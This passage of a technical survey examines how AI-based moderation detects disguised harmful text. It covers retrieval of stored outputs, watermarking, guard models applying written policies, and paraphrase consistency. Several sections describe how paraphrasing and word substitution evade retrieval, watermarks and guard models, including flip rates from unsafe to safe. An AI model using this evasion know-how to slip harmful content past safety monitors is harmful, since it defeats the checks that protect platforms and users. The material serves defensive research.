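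The final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a trial on live traffic in December 2025. The researchers contrast this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for their classifiers, but Anthropic's own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, and the plain exchange classifier refused fewer queries than the final system did. The 0.05% also includes any harmful queries that the system flagged correctly, so it isn't a false positive rate. The probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

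### Finding the original

An exchange classifier stops checking when the model finishes its answer, so it can't catch words that the user replaces afterwards. But the provider could still have the original. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed that providers store every answer their models write and let others search the collection. They wanted to help people such as teachers identify AI-written text, whether or not it was harmful.

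In the simplest version, the provider stores an embedding yᵢ of each answer. When someone submits a suspect text, the software computes its embedding y′ and finds the closest match:

score = maxᵢ cos(y′, yᵢ)

If the score is above a threshold, the software reports that the text probably came from the model. An unaltered answer scores 1, and a paraphrase should score somewhat less.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), by Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, argues that as machine-written text becomes more like human text, even the best possible detector approaches random guessing. Krishna and colleagues reply that the proof doesn't apply to their search method, because it compares the text with a record and doesn't rely on unusual wording.

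A record also overcomes the private-code argument in some cases. Suppose a member of the film forum posts a review saying that the captain takes up gardening. If the provider has a nearly identical review in which the captain dies, comparing the two shows what "gardening" replaced. Maiti and colleagues' program likewise needed the source document to restore the terms that spinners had replaced. The search can't help if the chatbot's original review also mentioned gardening.

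### How well the search worked

Krishna and colleagues trained a large paraphrasing model, DIPPER, on different English translations of the same novels. They used it to rewrite machine-written texts, then searched for the originals using a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of human-written texts. The table gives results for BM25, a standard search method that compares words and gives more weight to rare ones.

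| Rewritten text | Stored answers | Paraphrases traced |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers to questions, from three models | 3,000 | 96–98% |
| Continuations of Wikipedia passages by GPT-3.5 | 3,000 | 37% |
| Passages in the style of old books | 15 million | 97% |
| Passages in the style of Wikipedia | 15 million | 80% |
| Halves of two paraphrases joined together | 2 million | 56% |

The first two rows are for DIPPER's heaviest rewriting. Paraphrases of GPT-3.5's continuations kept the meaning less often than paraphrases of the other models' continuations, which may partly explain the low figure.

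The aim was to search by meaning, but BM25, which relies on the words two texts share, usually beat the embeddings. In one comparison, BM25 traced 95% of the paraphrases and the embeddings traced 75%. Relying on shared words should be less of a weakness against word substitution than against full paraphrase.

Short texts are a more serious problem. BM25 found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only 20 words to search with, and its results kept improving until it had around 50. Many comments and chat messages are shorter than that. The comments about electricity prices that OpenAI traced to a Chinese operation were also short. People complaining about a bill in one sentence have a limited number of ways to word it, so a search for such a comment could return a similar one by an unrelated user.

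Repeated paraphrasing also defeats the search. Sadasivan and colleagues found that the search worked well after one round of DIPPER, but its accuracy was close to 50% after five. They checked that the paraphrases were still fluent, but the survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that the experiment doesn't show whether the paraphrases had lost the original meaning or the search had failed to recognise it. If the meaning was gone, the failure wouldn't matter much for moderation. Krishna and colleagues expected repeated paraphrasing to change the meaning too much for the text to be useful.

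All of these tests date from 2023. Current language models probably paraphrase better than DIPPER, and current search methods probably do better than BM25, so the figures are a poor guide to how well search would find paraphrased text today.

### Scale and privacy

Storage isn't the main obstacle. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated that a month of ChatGPT's answers would fit on a portable hard disk, at about 5 terabytes. Searching them would take 130 seconds on a laptop and much less on a provider's own machines.

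Accuracy at that scale is harder to predict. The estimate assumed 2 billion answers a month, more than 100 times as many as in the largest test. As the collection in the Wikipedia test grew from 1 million to 15 million answers, the share of paraphrases traced fell from 90% to 80%. On the book passages, it fell by only one percentage point. Storing more answers also makes it more likely that someone's own writing will resemble one of them. An error rate of 1%, which the researchers acknowledge is probably too high in practice, would falsely match 10,000 of every million posts that people had written themselves.

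Some false matches have causes other than chance. A model may reproduce a famous speech from its training data, and the search would then attribute the speech to the model. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the training data to recognise such cases. Sadasivan and colleagues also found it easy to make the search misclassify human writing as machine-written. If a platform punished people for matches, someone could use this to get an innocent person punished.

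The collection would contain private conversations, since answers often repeat what the user has said about their health, work or family. Anyone who could search it freely might learn what another person had discussed. Krishna and colleagues therefore propose that providers admit only trusted users, limit the number of searches and return only a yes or a no.

A yes alone isn't very useful for moderation, because it means only that a language model probably wrote the first version of a post, and people use language models for plenty of harmless posts. The moderator needs to know what the original said. The provider could judge the original itself and send the platform a verdict instead of the text, but it would then have to apply the platform's rules.

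Users may also ask for their data to be deleted, as European data protection law allows, and people with something to hide have a reason to ask. Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting machine-written text could justify overriding such requests, under the law's exceptions for free expression, legal claims and legal obligations. That seems optimistic for a permanent archive of everyone's conversations. At the time, OpenAI kept chats for 30 days after users had turned off their history. An archive with that limit could not be used to detect a text that someone altered and posted two months after generating it.

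Each provider can search only its own answers, so a platform would have to ask every provider about every suspect post. People with a strong reason to avoid the archive could also run an open-weight model at home, which leaves no record with any provider.

### Watermarks and the European rules

A watermark lets a provider recognise its model's text without storing it. In the best-known method, software divides the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words before each new word, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. Readers don't notice, but a program that knows the rule can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a text of T words should contain about T/2 green words by chance, and the program calculates

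z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

where G is the number it finds. With 130 green words out of 200, z is about 4.2. Chance alone would produce a value above 4 in about 3 texts out of 100,000.

Replacing words lowers the count of green words, because software that doesn't know the rule picks red words about as often. Krishna and colleagues found that DIPPER's heaviest rewriting cut detection of one model's watermarked text from 100% to 57%. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, reports that paraphrasing texts about 200 tokens long lowered AUC by 5 to 15 percentage points. These results are compatible, since a detector can rank most texts correctly and still miss many watermarked ones at a strict threshold.

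European regulators have emphasised watermarks more than logs. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make machine-written text recognisable to software. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduces a voluntary code on how to comply. Under the code, providers should also offer tools that let users, authorities and researchers check where a text came from, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice On Marking And Labelling* (2026). The law firm Freshfields explains that logging the model's answers is optional, whereas the first draft had required it "where necessary".

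*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to watermark what its models write in the EU. A watermark contains neither the prompt nor the original wording, so a moderator can't use it to work out what a replaced word stood for. The code also exempts texts under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which would include most comments and chat messages that a platform has to judge.

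## Judging a whole text by examples or by written rules

A detector that has worked out what a post means still has to decide whether the forum forbids it. This is the third premise of the argument for judging meaning. An operator can show the software what is forbidden by giving it either earlier decisions to imitate or the written rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches to common law, where judges follow earlier rulings, and civil law, where they apply a code.

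### Comparing a text with labelled examples

Suppose a football forum forbids contempt for goalkeepers, and its moderators keep a collection of old posts labelled "forbidden" or "allowed". When a new post arrives, software computes its embedding, finds the old post whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it, and copies that post's label. A more cautious version uses the most common label among the ten closest posts.

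Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning. The invented embeddings below have only three numbers, which stand for how much a text is about goalkeepers, uselessness and objecting to what someone said. The collection contains two old posts: "Goalkeepers are useless", with the embedding (3, 4, 0) and the label "forbidden", and "Our goalkeeper is on the bench", with the embedding (1, 0, 0) and the label "allowed".

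| New post | Embedding | Similarity to the forbidden post | Similarity to the allowed post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keepers contribute nothing | (2, 3, 0) | 0.998 | 0.55 |
| It's wrong to call goalkeepers useless | (3, 4, 2) | 0.93 | 0.56 |

The first new post's similarity to the forbidden one is (2×3 + 3×4) / (√13 × 5) = 0.998. The software correctly flags it even though the two posts share no words, which is why embeddings are attractive as a defence against word substitution.

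The software also flags the second post, which condemns the insult. A writer usually has to mention an opinion to reject it, so the condemnation shares most of its content with the insult. A minimum similarity of 0.95 would separate these two posts, but it would also let through any insult whose wording moved its embedding a little further away.

The moderators could add "Stop saying goalkeepers are useless" to the collection as an allowed post. If its embedding were (3, 3, 2), its similarity to the condemnation would be 0.99, and the software would now copy the right label. But it might then also allow "It's wrong to call goalkeepers useful", because embeddings often place opposites close together.

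Majumdar and colleagues' data give some idea of how often a post that resembles a harmful one is safe. They computed embeddings for 40 million posts from the social network Bluesky. For each of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, they picked the most similar post that it had not labelled. The researchers read these neighbours and judged 34.6% of them to be unsafe, compared with 2.7% of randomly chosen posts. Similarity was therefore a good way to find posts worth checking, but software that flagged all these neighbours would have been wrong about two times in three. Similarity would probably do somewhat better in ordinary use, since the researchers had excluded neighbours that Bluesky had already labelled.

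### Giving the model a rule

A language model can apply a written rule to a post directly. The forum might write, "Posts must not express contempt for goalkeepers. Members may mention such views to criticise them." The second sentence explicitly allows the condemnation, which a collection of examples can only imply. The moderators could also add a code word to the rule as soon as they worked out its meaning.

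Some models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and others answer at once. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a guard model of the second kind. It has 3 billion weights, which is small for a language model. The operator gives it a general instruction, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this post express contempt for goalkeepers?" and the post itself. The model computes a value for the answer "yes" and another for "no", and the score is

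s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If the values were 2 and 0.5, the score would be 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82. By default, the software flags any score above 0.5.

A model trained only to separate safe texts from unsafe ones might answer "yes" to any question about an unpleasant text. To prevent this, Calvi and colleagues paired each harmful text with a question that fitted it and another about a neighbouring kind of harm, for which the right answer was "no". They tested the model with questions about 52 kinds of harm, which they had defined separately from those used in training. One question asked whether a text described deliberate physical harm. They paired it with a text that did and one about a kidnapping, which is harmful but doesn't fit the question.

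In a preliminary version of this test, the model had an F1 of 0 before safety training because it answered "no" every time. Training on public collections raised the score to 61%, and adding the specially written pairs raised it to 84%. The finished model, which blends several versions, scored 91.3% on the final test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters that reads a written policy and reasons about it, scored 94.1%. These are the developers' own results on their own test, as are most guard-model results below.

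A model may also rely on what it has already learned about harmful text instead of following the rule it is given. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes how its developers tried to prevent this. They kept the text the same, added an exemption to the rule or widened its scope, and worked out the correct label again, so a text could be forbidden in one training example and allowed in the next. On the developers' own test of changing rules, their model was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

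### Written rules against examples on Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two approaches. Bluesky publishes both its posts and its moderation labels, so the researchers could collect 1.14 billion posts and 11.9 million labels from March to December 2025. From these they built a test with four sets of 1,000 posts, many of which contain images:

- random posts,
- posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels,
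- the unlabelled neighbours described above,
- posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities, which they expected to be harmless.

Two of the researchers labelled every post according to Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled most of the disagreements. They judged that 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were unsafe, and that none of the posts from organisations were.

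The researchers tested ten open-weight models that can read text and images, along with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In the tests with written rules, every model received short definitions of the labels, 242 words in all. Some versions of the prompt added Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the principles behind the rules, or details about what each label covers and which exceptions apply. The full policy had 177 rules and 3,014 words. Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions its human moderators follow, so the researchers took much of the detail from the documentation for Hive, the commercial image classifier Bluesky uses.

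The details helped more than the principles did, roughly halving the share of posts that the models flagged and improving F1 scores by up to 25%. With only the short definitions, the models flagged far more posts than people did. For example, the detailed definition of rudeness exempts crude language that isn't an attack on anyone, such as swearing at a broken printer, but the short definition doesn't include this exemption.

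In the tests with examples, the models received the short definitions, ten posts for each of Bluesky's labels and ten harmless posts. The researchers tried random examples, the most typical examples of each label (those closest to the average embedding), and the examples most similar to the post under review. The typical examples worked best. The table compares them with the full written policy on the random posts.

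| System | Precision, rules | Recall, rules | F1, rules | Precision, examples | Recall, examples | F1, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own system had a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.12 and an F1 score of 0.22. The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is low if either is low.

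The random set contained very few unsafe posts. The study gives their share as 2.7% in one place and 2.4% in another, and the recall figures are consistent with 24 unsafe posts. Assuming that count, Bluesky caught 3 and flagged no harmless posts. Gemini and Gemma each found 16 with the written rules, but Gemini also flagged about 13 harmless posts and Gemma about 22. The models clearly found more unsafe posts than Bluesky did, but the differences between the best models are less certain because a single post changes recall by about four percentage points.

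Systems with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors. When given examples instead of rules, Gemma found 22 of the 24 unsafe posts, but its false alarms rose from about 22 to about 49. A forum whose moderators read every flagged post might prefer the examples, while one that deletes posts automatically would have good reason to prefer the rules, or even Bluesky's cautious system.

The comparison is also a little unfair to Bluesky. Its automatic checks cover images, and it leaves rudeness, intolerance and threats to human moderators, so much of what it missed may be text that no software checked. The models' scores also combine text and images, so they only roughly measure how well the models apply rules to text alone.

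### Why the closest examples did worst

The examples most similar to the post being judged produced the most false alarms, though one might expect a model to learn the most from them. Averaged over ten models, the false positive rate on the random posts was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with randomly chosen ones and 28.7% with the most similar ones. Wrong verdicts of "rude" rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with similar ones. Gemini was an exception and flagged fewer than 6% of the posts with any set of examples.

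Majumdar and colleagues suspect that the similar examples led several models to match superficial words or visual features. The harmless examples may have made this worse, because they all came from organisations, which rarely swear in public. A harmless post containing a swear word would therefore bring up ten rude posts that resembled it and hardly any harmless ones that did. The goalkeeper forum had the same trouble until its moderators added an allowed condemnation to the collection. A collection with many allowed posts that resemble forbidden ones might do better, but the study didn't test one.

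The examples also contained mistakes. Bluesky had labeled them, and the researchers had disagreed with about one in six of its labels in their own sample.

Examples also cost more, because the model has to process all of them, including images, for every post. Labelling all 4,000 posts with the written policy cost $41 with Gemini and $63 with GPT-5.6. Using typical examples raised this to $113 and $2,001, and using the most similar examples raised it to $494 and $2,553. Gemma took about 6.5 times as long with typical examples as with the written policy. Part of this delay came from the test design, because the examples didn't fit into one request and the researchers had to send each post to the open-weight models three times.

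Gemini with the full policy was the cheaper method, at about one cent per post, but checking every post the researchers had collected would still have cost more than $11 million. Software could reduce the cost by sending only doubtful posts to the expensive model, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

### The errors that remained

Gemini and Gemma both missed about a third of the unsafe random posts when they had the written rules, and nearly half of the posts that Gemini flagged were harmless. Precision was much higher on the posts that Bluesky had labelled, at 0.88 for Gemini, mainly because most of those posts were unsafe.

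Some disagreements between models had little to do with understanding the text. One angry post about the government ended with the words "Kill it with fire!" Gemma classified it as safe because it was political exaggeration. Qwen3.5, another open-weight model, classified it as a threat because it seemed to incite violence. Both models identified what the post was about, and each could quote a rule to support its verdict, so better decoding of words wouldn't resolve such a case.

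Two of the researchers reviewed the posts on which Gemma and Qwen disagreed and chose the better verdict for each, but they often disagreed too. Their agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For posts that one model called rude and the other called safe, the researchers preferred the same verdict 40% of the time. A detector can't apply a rule reliably if the people who wrote the test can't agree on what the rule requires. Whether the third premise holds therefore depends partly on the rule, since "Don't reveal the ending" is easier to apply than "Don't be rude".

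The researchers also asked the models to quote the rules that supported their verdicts. Between them, Gemma and Qwen left 40% of the 177 rules uncited, and most of those came from the general guidelines. This suggests that a platform could shorten its policy without losing much. But the models quoted the rules after giving their verdicts, so the quotations may not show what led to those verdicts.

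In all of these tests, the models received each post without its thread or the pages it linked to. The people who labelled the posts didn't see these either, so they would label a post safe if it was harmful only as a reply, and a model that let it through would be scored as correct.

### Guard models outside their developers' tests

Majumdar and colleagues also tried two guard models, Shieldstral and Llama Guard 4, on the Bluesky posts. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on a fixed list of harms. The table gives both models' results on the random posts, along with those of general-purpose models from the same families.

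| Model | Policy | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Llama Guard 4 did better with Bluesky's policy than with its own, but it never matched the general model. It often missed insults and other rudeness even when the policy it was given defined them. The study concludes that training on a fixed list of harms makes a model hard to redirect with written instructions.

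Shieldstral had the opposite problem. It found nearly all the unsafe posts but flagged a third of all posts. This result is far from the 91.3% its developers reported, and how the researchers questioned the model may explain much of the gap. They asked it ten questions about each post, one for each label, and flagged the post if any answer was "yes". If each question had a 4% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the model would wrongly flag 1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34% of harmless posts. Harmful posts are also far rarer on Bluesky than in the developers' test, so false alarms reduce precision much more.

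The researchers used Shieldstral's default threshold of 0.5, and a higher one would probably have removed many of the false alarms. The general Mistral model in the comparison also appears to be the version with 24 billion weights, eight times as many as Shieldstral has. The result is therefore weak evidence that safety training made the model worse, and better evidence that a high score on a balanced benchmark doesn't carry over to an ordinary feed.

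### What reasoning adds and what it costs

A model that writes out its reasoning can go through a rule and its exceptions step by step, and a moderator can read the result. But it generates the reasoning one token at a time, which takes much longer than producing a single word. Comparing accuracy and delay fairly requires testing on the same texts and hardware.

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. AdaGuard, a small guard model from the American bank Capital One, reads a list of written policies and can reason about all of them, none of them or only those it predicts will be difficult. The researchers ran it and several other models on the same four graphics processors. The F1 scores in the table are averages over five public safety benchmarks and the researchers' own collection of unfamiliar policies.

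| Model | Reasoning | Average F1 | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard | None | 89.3% | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard | When needed | 90.3% | 7.5 |
| AdaGuard | Always | 89.7% | 11.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Low effort | 90.5% | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Medium effort | 90.0% | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | High effort | 82.0% | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion weights) | Default | 90.3% | 3.9 |

Reasoning about everything made AdaGuard more than four times as slow and improved its average by less than half a percentage point. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was almost eight times as slow and much less accurate at high effort than at low effort. Kazemi Rad and colleagues don't explain the drop in accuracy. Calvi and colleagues ran gpt-oss-safeguard at high effort when they compared it with Shieldstral, and the two models tied at 84.9% on the text benchmarks. If high effort also reduces accuracy on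 those benchmarks, a lower setting might have put gpt-oss-safeguard ahead.

Reasoning helps more with hard examples than the averages show. Kazemi Rad and colleagues divided their examples into easy and hard ones by how often three other models agreed on the verdict. Reasoning made little difference on the easy examples, but on the hard ones it raised F1 by 7 to 9 points in earlier versions of the model. Posts with disguised meanings may well be hard examples, but the researchers didn't test that.

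To teach AdaGuard when to reason, the researchers had it judge the same case with and without reasoning during training. It earned 1.5 points if the reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and lost 1.25 if the reasoning spoiled a right one. If both verdicts were right, it earned 1 point for a hard case and 0.8 for an easy one, a small penalty for unnecessary reasoning. Without this scheme, the model soon reasoned about everything. When the researchers used the scheme and had another model grade the quality of the reasoning, AdaGuard reasoned about roughly a third of the policies and was just as accurate.

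These records also show that, near the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model used it and made a right verdict wrong in about 17%, a net benefit of only about six cases in a hundred. Even when a moderator finds the model's explanation persuasive, the model might have been right without it.

Gemma 4, a general-purpose model with no training as a guard model, did as well as AdaGuard's selective mode in about half the time, but AdaGuard needs much less memory. The researchers also made the collection of unfamiliar policies with the same software that produced their training data, and they acknowledge that policies from real services would be a better test.

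NVIDIA's results support the same conclusion. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, tested a guard model with 4 billion weights on policies that operators might write for fields such as health or finance. Its average F1 score was 0.85 both with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, it returned a verdict on a short text in about 33 milliseconds. This figure isn't comparable with AdaGuard's delays because the texts and set-up were different. Singh and colleagues recommend direct answers for routine filtering, and reasoning only when people need to review a decision or check how the model applied a policy.

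SingGuard uses a similar compromise. In its intermediate mode, the model first answers "safe" or "unsafe" and reasons further only if it isn't confident. This saves time on easy posts, but a well-disguised message can also get a confident "safe", in which case the model skips the reasoning that might have caught the disguise.

### A small model that answers in one step

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that doesn't generate text and has only 0.3 billion weights. Its input is the names of possible labels, such as "safe", "unsafe" and 14 kinds of harm, followed by the text to be judged. The model processes the labels and text together, so each label's representation depends on the text and each word's representation depends on the labels. A small calculation then turns each label's representation into a score. An operator can choose which groups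 of labels to include, but can't rely on the model to work through a long policy with exceptions.

GLiGuard's average F1 score was 87.7% on five benchmarks of requests to chatbots, compared with 89.4% for the best of six larger guard models. On four benchmarks of chatbots' answers, it scored 82.7% and the best larger model scored 84.1%. On a single graphics processor, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds to process a text of 64 tokens and 73 milliseconds for one of 1,024 tokens. Qwen3Guard-8B, a more accurate model from Alibaba, took 426 and 486 milliseconds respectively. GLiGuard could therefore be fast enough for a forum to run on every post.

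GLiGuard's weak point was XSTest, a benchmark that contains many harmless texts resembling harmful ones. GLiGuard scored 74.3%, compared with 94.7% for WildGuard, an older and larger model. Zaratiana and colleagues found that the part of GLiGuard that identifies kinds of harm sometimes reacted to surface cues, and they list sensitivity to harmless trigger words among the problems still to solve. So although GLiGuard reads the whole text, it seems to do surface moderation at least some of the time. This matters for word substitution because a model that reacts to trigger words when they are harmless may also miss a harmful message from which someone has removed them.

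### Tests with altered wording

The scores in this comparison don't measure how well a model resists word substitution. Two detectors that each catch 90 of the 100 harmful texts in a benchmark would get the same score, even if one still caught 88 and the other only 50 after software replaced a few words in every text.

Majumdar and colleagues used posts as people had written them. Some may have contained code words, but the study didn't compare coded posts with plain versions of the same message. The main results for Shieldstral, AdaGuard, Nemotron 3.5 and GLiGuard don't include such a comparison either, and the figures for gpt-oss-safeguard come from the same tests as Shieldstral's and AdaGuard's. During training, Shieldstral's developers reworded the instructions and questions so that operators could phrase a rule as they liked, but that doesn't teach the model to give the same verdict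 when someone rewords the post.

Several of the benchmarks include prompts that people wrote to get around a chatbot's safeguards. GLiGuard scored 99% on one of these benchmarks, HarmBench. Such prompts often put a forbidden request inside a story or a role-playing game, and a detector can learn to recognise this framing, which a post with a few replaced words doesn't have. SingGuard's benchmark seems to come closest to testing word substitution, since one of its categories of attack changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. But the developers' headline scores are averages over 35 datasets, so they don't show how the model did on that category.

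The nearest evidence comes from Becker and colleagues' experiments, in which most of the altered texts got past OpenAI's newer moderation model. That model uses fixed categories and doesn't read a policy, so a model that reasons about a written rule might do better. To find out, researchers would have to start with texts that such a model already catches, replace words in them, ask people whether the texts still mean the same thing, and count how many the model still flags.

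## Giving the same verdict to the same meaning

A test of that kind would measure consistency, which is the fourth premise of the argument for judging meaning. A detector is consistent if it gives every paraphrase of a text the same label as the text itself. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, write the condition as

label(G(aᵢ)) = label(G(a₀)) for every aᵢ in A,

where G is the detector, a₀ is the original text and A is the set of its paraphrases.

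A detector that labels every text safe is perfectly consistent but catches nothing. A detector can also be accurate but very inconsistent, like the one that caught nineteen of a message's twenty wordings.

### How often guard models change their verdict

Pinneri and Louizos at Qualcomm measure inconsistency with the label flip rate, the share of original texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the detector's verdict. If a detector missed one wording of every harmful text and caught all the others, its flip rate for those texts would be 100%.

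They tested three open-weight guard models in two sizes each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each model rates the safety of a chatbot's answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest and anything below 0.5 counts as unsafe.

The texts came from Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model from Alibaba. It answered prompts from ToxiGen, the partly machine-written collection that the audit of five commercial services also used. It then reworded each answer several times, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone, and checked whether each rewording meant the same as the original. The researchers kept only the rewordings that passed and sorted the original answers into three bands by the guard model's score: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more).

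| Guard model | Flip rate, confidently unsafe | Flip rate, ambiguous | Flip rate, confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are not very surprising, since a score only has to move from 0.48 to 0.52. The first column is more worrying. Half the answers that the larger Llama Guard confidently rejected had a paraphrase that it accepted, while only one in 400 of the answers it confidently accepted had a paraphrase that it rejected. The common flip, from unsafe to safe, is the one that someone disguising a harmful text needs.

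The rates in the first column may be misleading for several reasons. They probably rest on few answers, since 35.7% matches 5 out of 14 and 53.1% matches 17 out of 32. If most answers scored as safe, some of the low scores may have come from accidental wording that almost any rewording would remove. Qwen may also have softened some of the answers, as GPT-4o-mini did with most of the offensive sentences in Ferrara and colleagues' experiment, and a guard model may be right to accept a softened answer.

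The label flip rate also depends on the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase independently has a probability q of changing the verdict, the chance that at least one of n does so is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.07 and ten paraphrases, that is 52%, even though a single random rewording changes the verdict only 7% of the time. The flip rate is still the right measure for someone who can try several wordings and keep the one that works.

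People also wrote two sets of paraphrases for the study and checked them by hand, one of a chatbot declining a request and the other of it agreeing with the user. These guard models read the user's prompt as well as the answer. The larger Llama Guard gave each refusal an average score of at least 0.95, but with at least one prompt it scored "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" 0.96 lower than the standard refusal, which means it judged a plain refusal almost certainly unsafe.

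### Training on sets of paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos then used the paraphrases to train the guard models. They picked one target score for each set of paraphrases and adjusted the model to score all of them close to it. Nobody has to label anything, since the target comes from the model's own scores.

Suppose a guard model gives five wordings of a harmful answer the scores 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90. It rejects the first four and accepts the fifth. Training the model to give all five the mean score, 0.294, would lower the high score but also raise the four low ones, which were right. Over many sets, a few high scores could make the model more lenient in general.

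The researchers' method tries to avoid this in four steps.

1. It converts each score p to its log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores that lie close to 0 or 1. The five scores become −2.197, −1.992, −1.735, −1.386 and 2.197.
2. It measures whether the scores lean to one side, using B = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the list. Here B = (−1.992 − 1.386 + 3.470) / 0.606, or about 0.15. A positive value means the scores stretch further upwards than downwards.
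3. For a set that stretches upwards, the target is the 25th percentile, in this case 0.12. For one that stretches downwards it is the 75th percentile, and for a roughly symmetrical one the 40th.
4. It trains the model to reduce the average distance from the target, L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|, where p̂ is the target. In the example L = (0.02 + 0 + 0.03 + 0.08 + 0.78) / 5 = 0.182. The fifth wording accounts for most of this, so lowering its score helps most.

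The lean doesn't depend on the outlier, because B uses only the middle of the list and would be the same if the top score were 0.25 instead of 0.90.

A more serious limitation is that the method makes a model's verdicts consistent, whether or not they are correct. If the guard model had scored the same harmful answer 0.10, 0.80, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, the low score would skew the set downwards and the target would be 0.88. Training would then push the only correct score, 0.10, towards the four wrong ones.

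The comparison of targets shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Using the mean as the target gave some of the lowest flip rates, but it did so by pushing scores upwards. Some models had no answers left in the confidently unsafe band, and accuracy fell on BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. With the percentile method, accuracy rose for five of the six models.

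### What the training achieved

Pinneri and Louizos report that the average flip rate across the three bands and six models fell from 36% to 15%. This drop overstates the improvement, because training moves answers between bands as well as changing verdicts.

The researchers show the effect themselves with temperature scaling, a standard way to make a model less overconfident by dividing every log-odds value by the same number, T. With T = 5, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.61 and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.39. A score can leave a confident band but never cross 0.5, so every verdict stays the same. Yet when they applied this to ShieldGemma, its flip rate in the ambiguous band fell from about 50% to 3%, only because so many stable answers had moved into that band.

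A split at 0.5 avoids the problem. The table gives the flip rates before and after training for answers that each model called unsafe and for those it called safe.

| Guard model | Flip rate, called unsafe | Flip rate, called safe | Accuracy on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
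| Granite Guardian, 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

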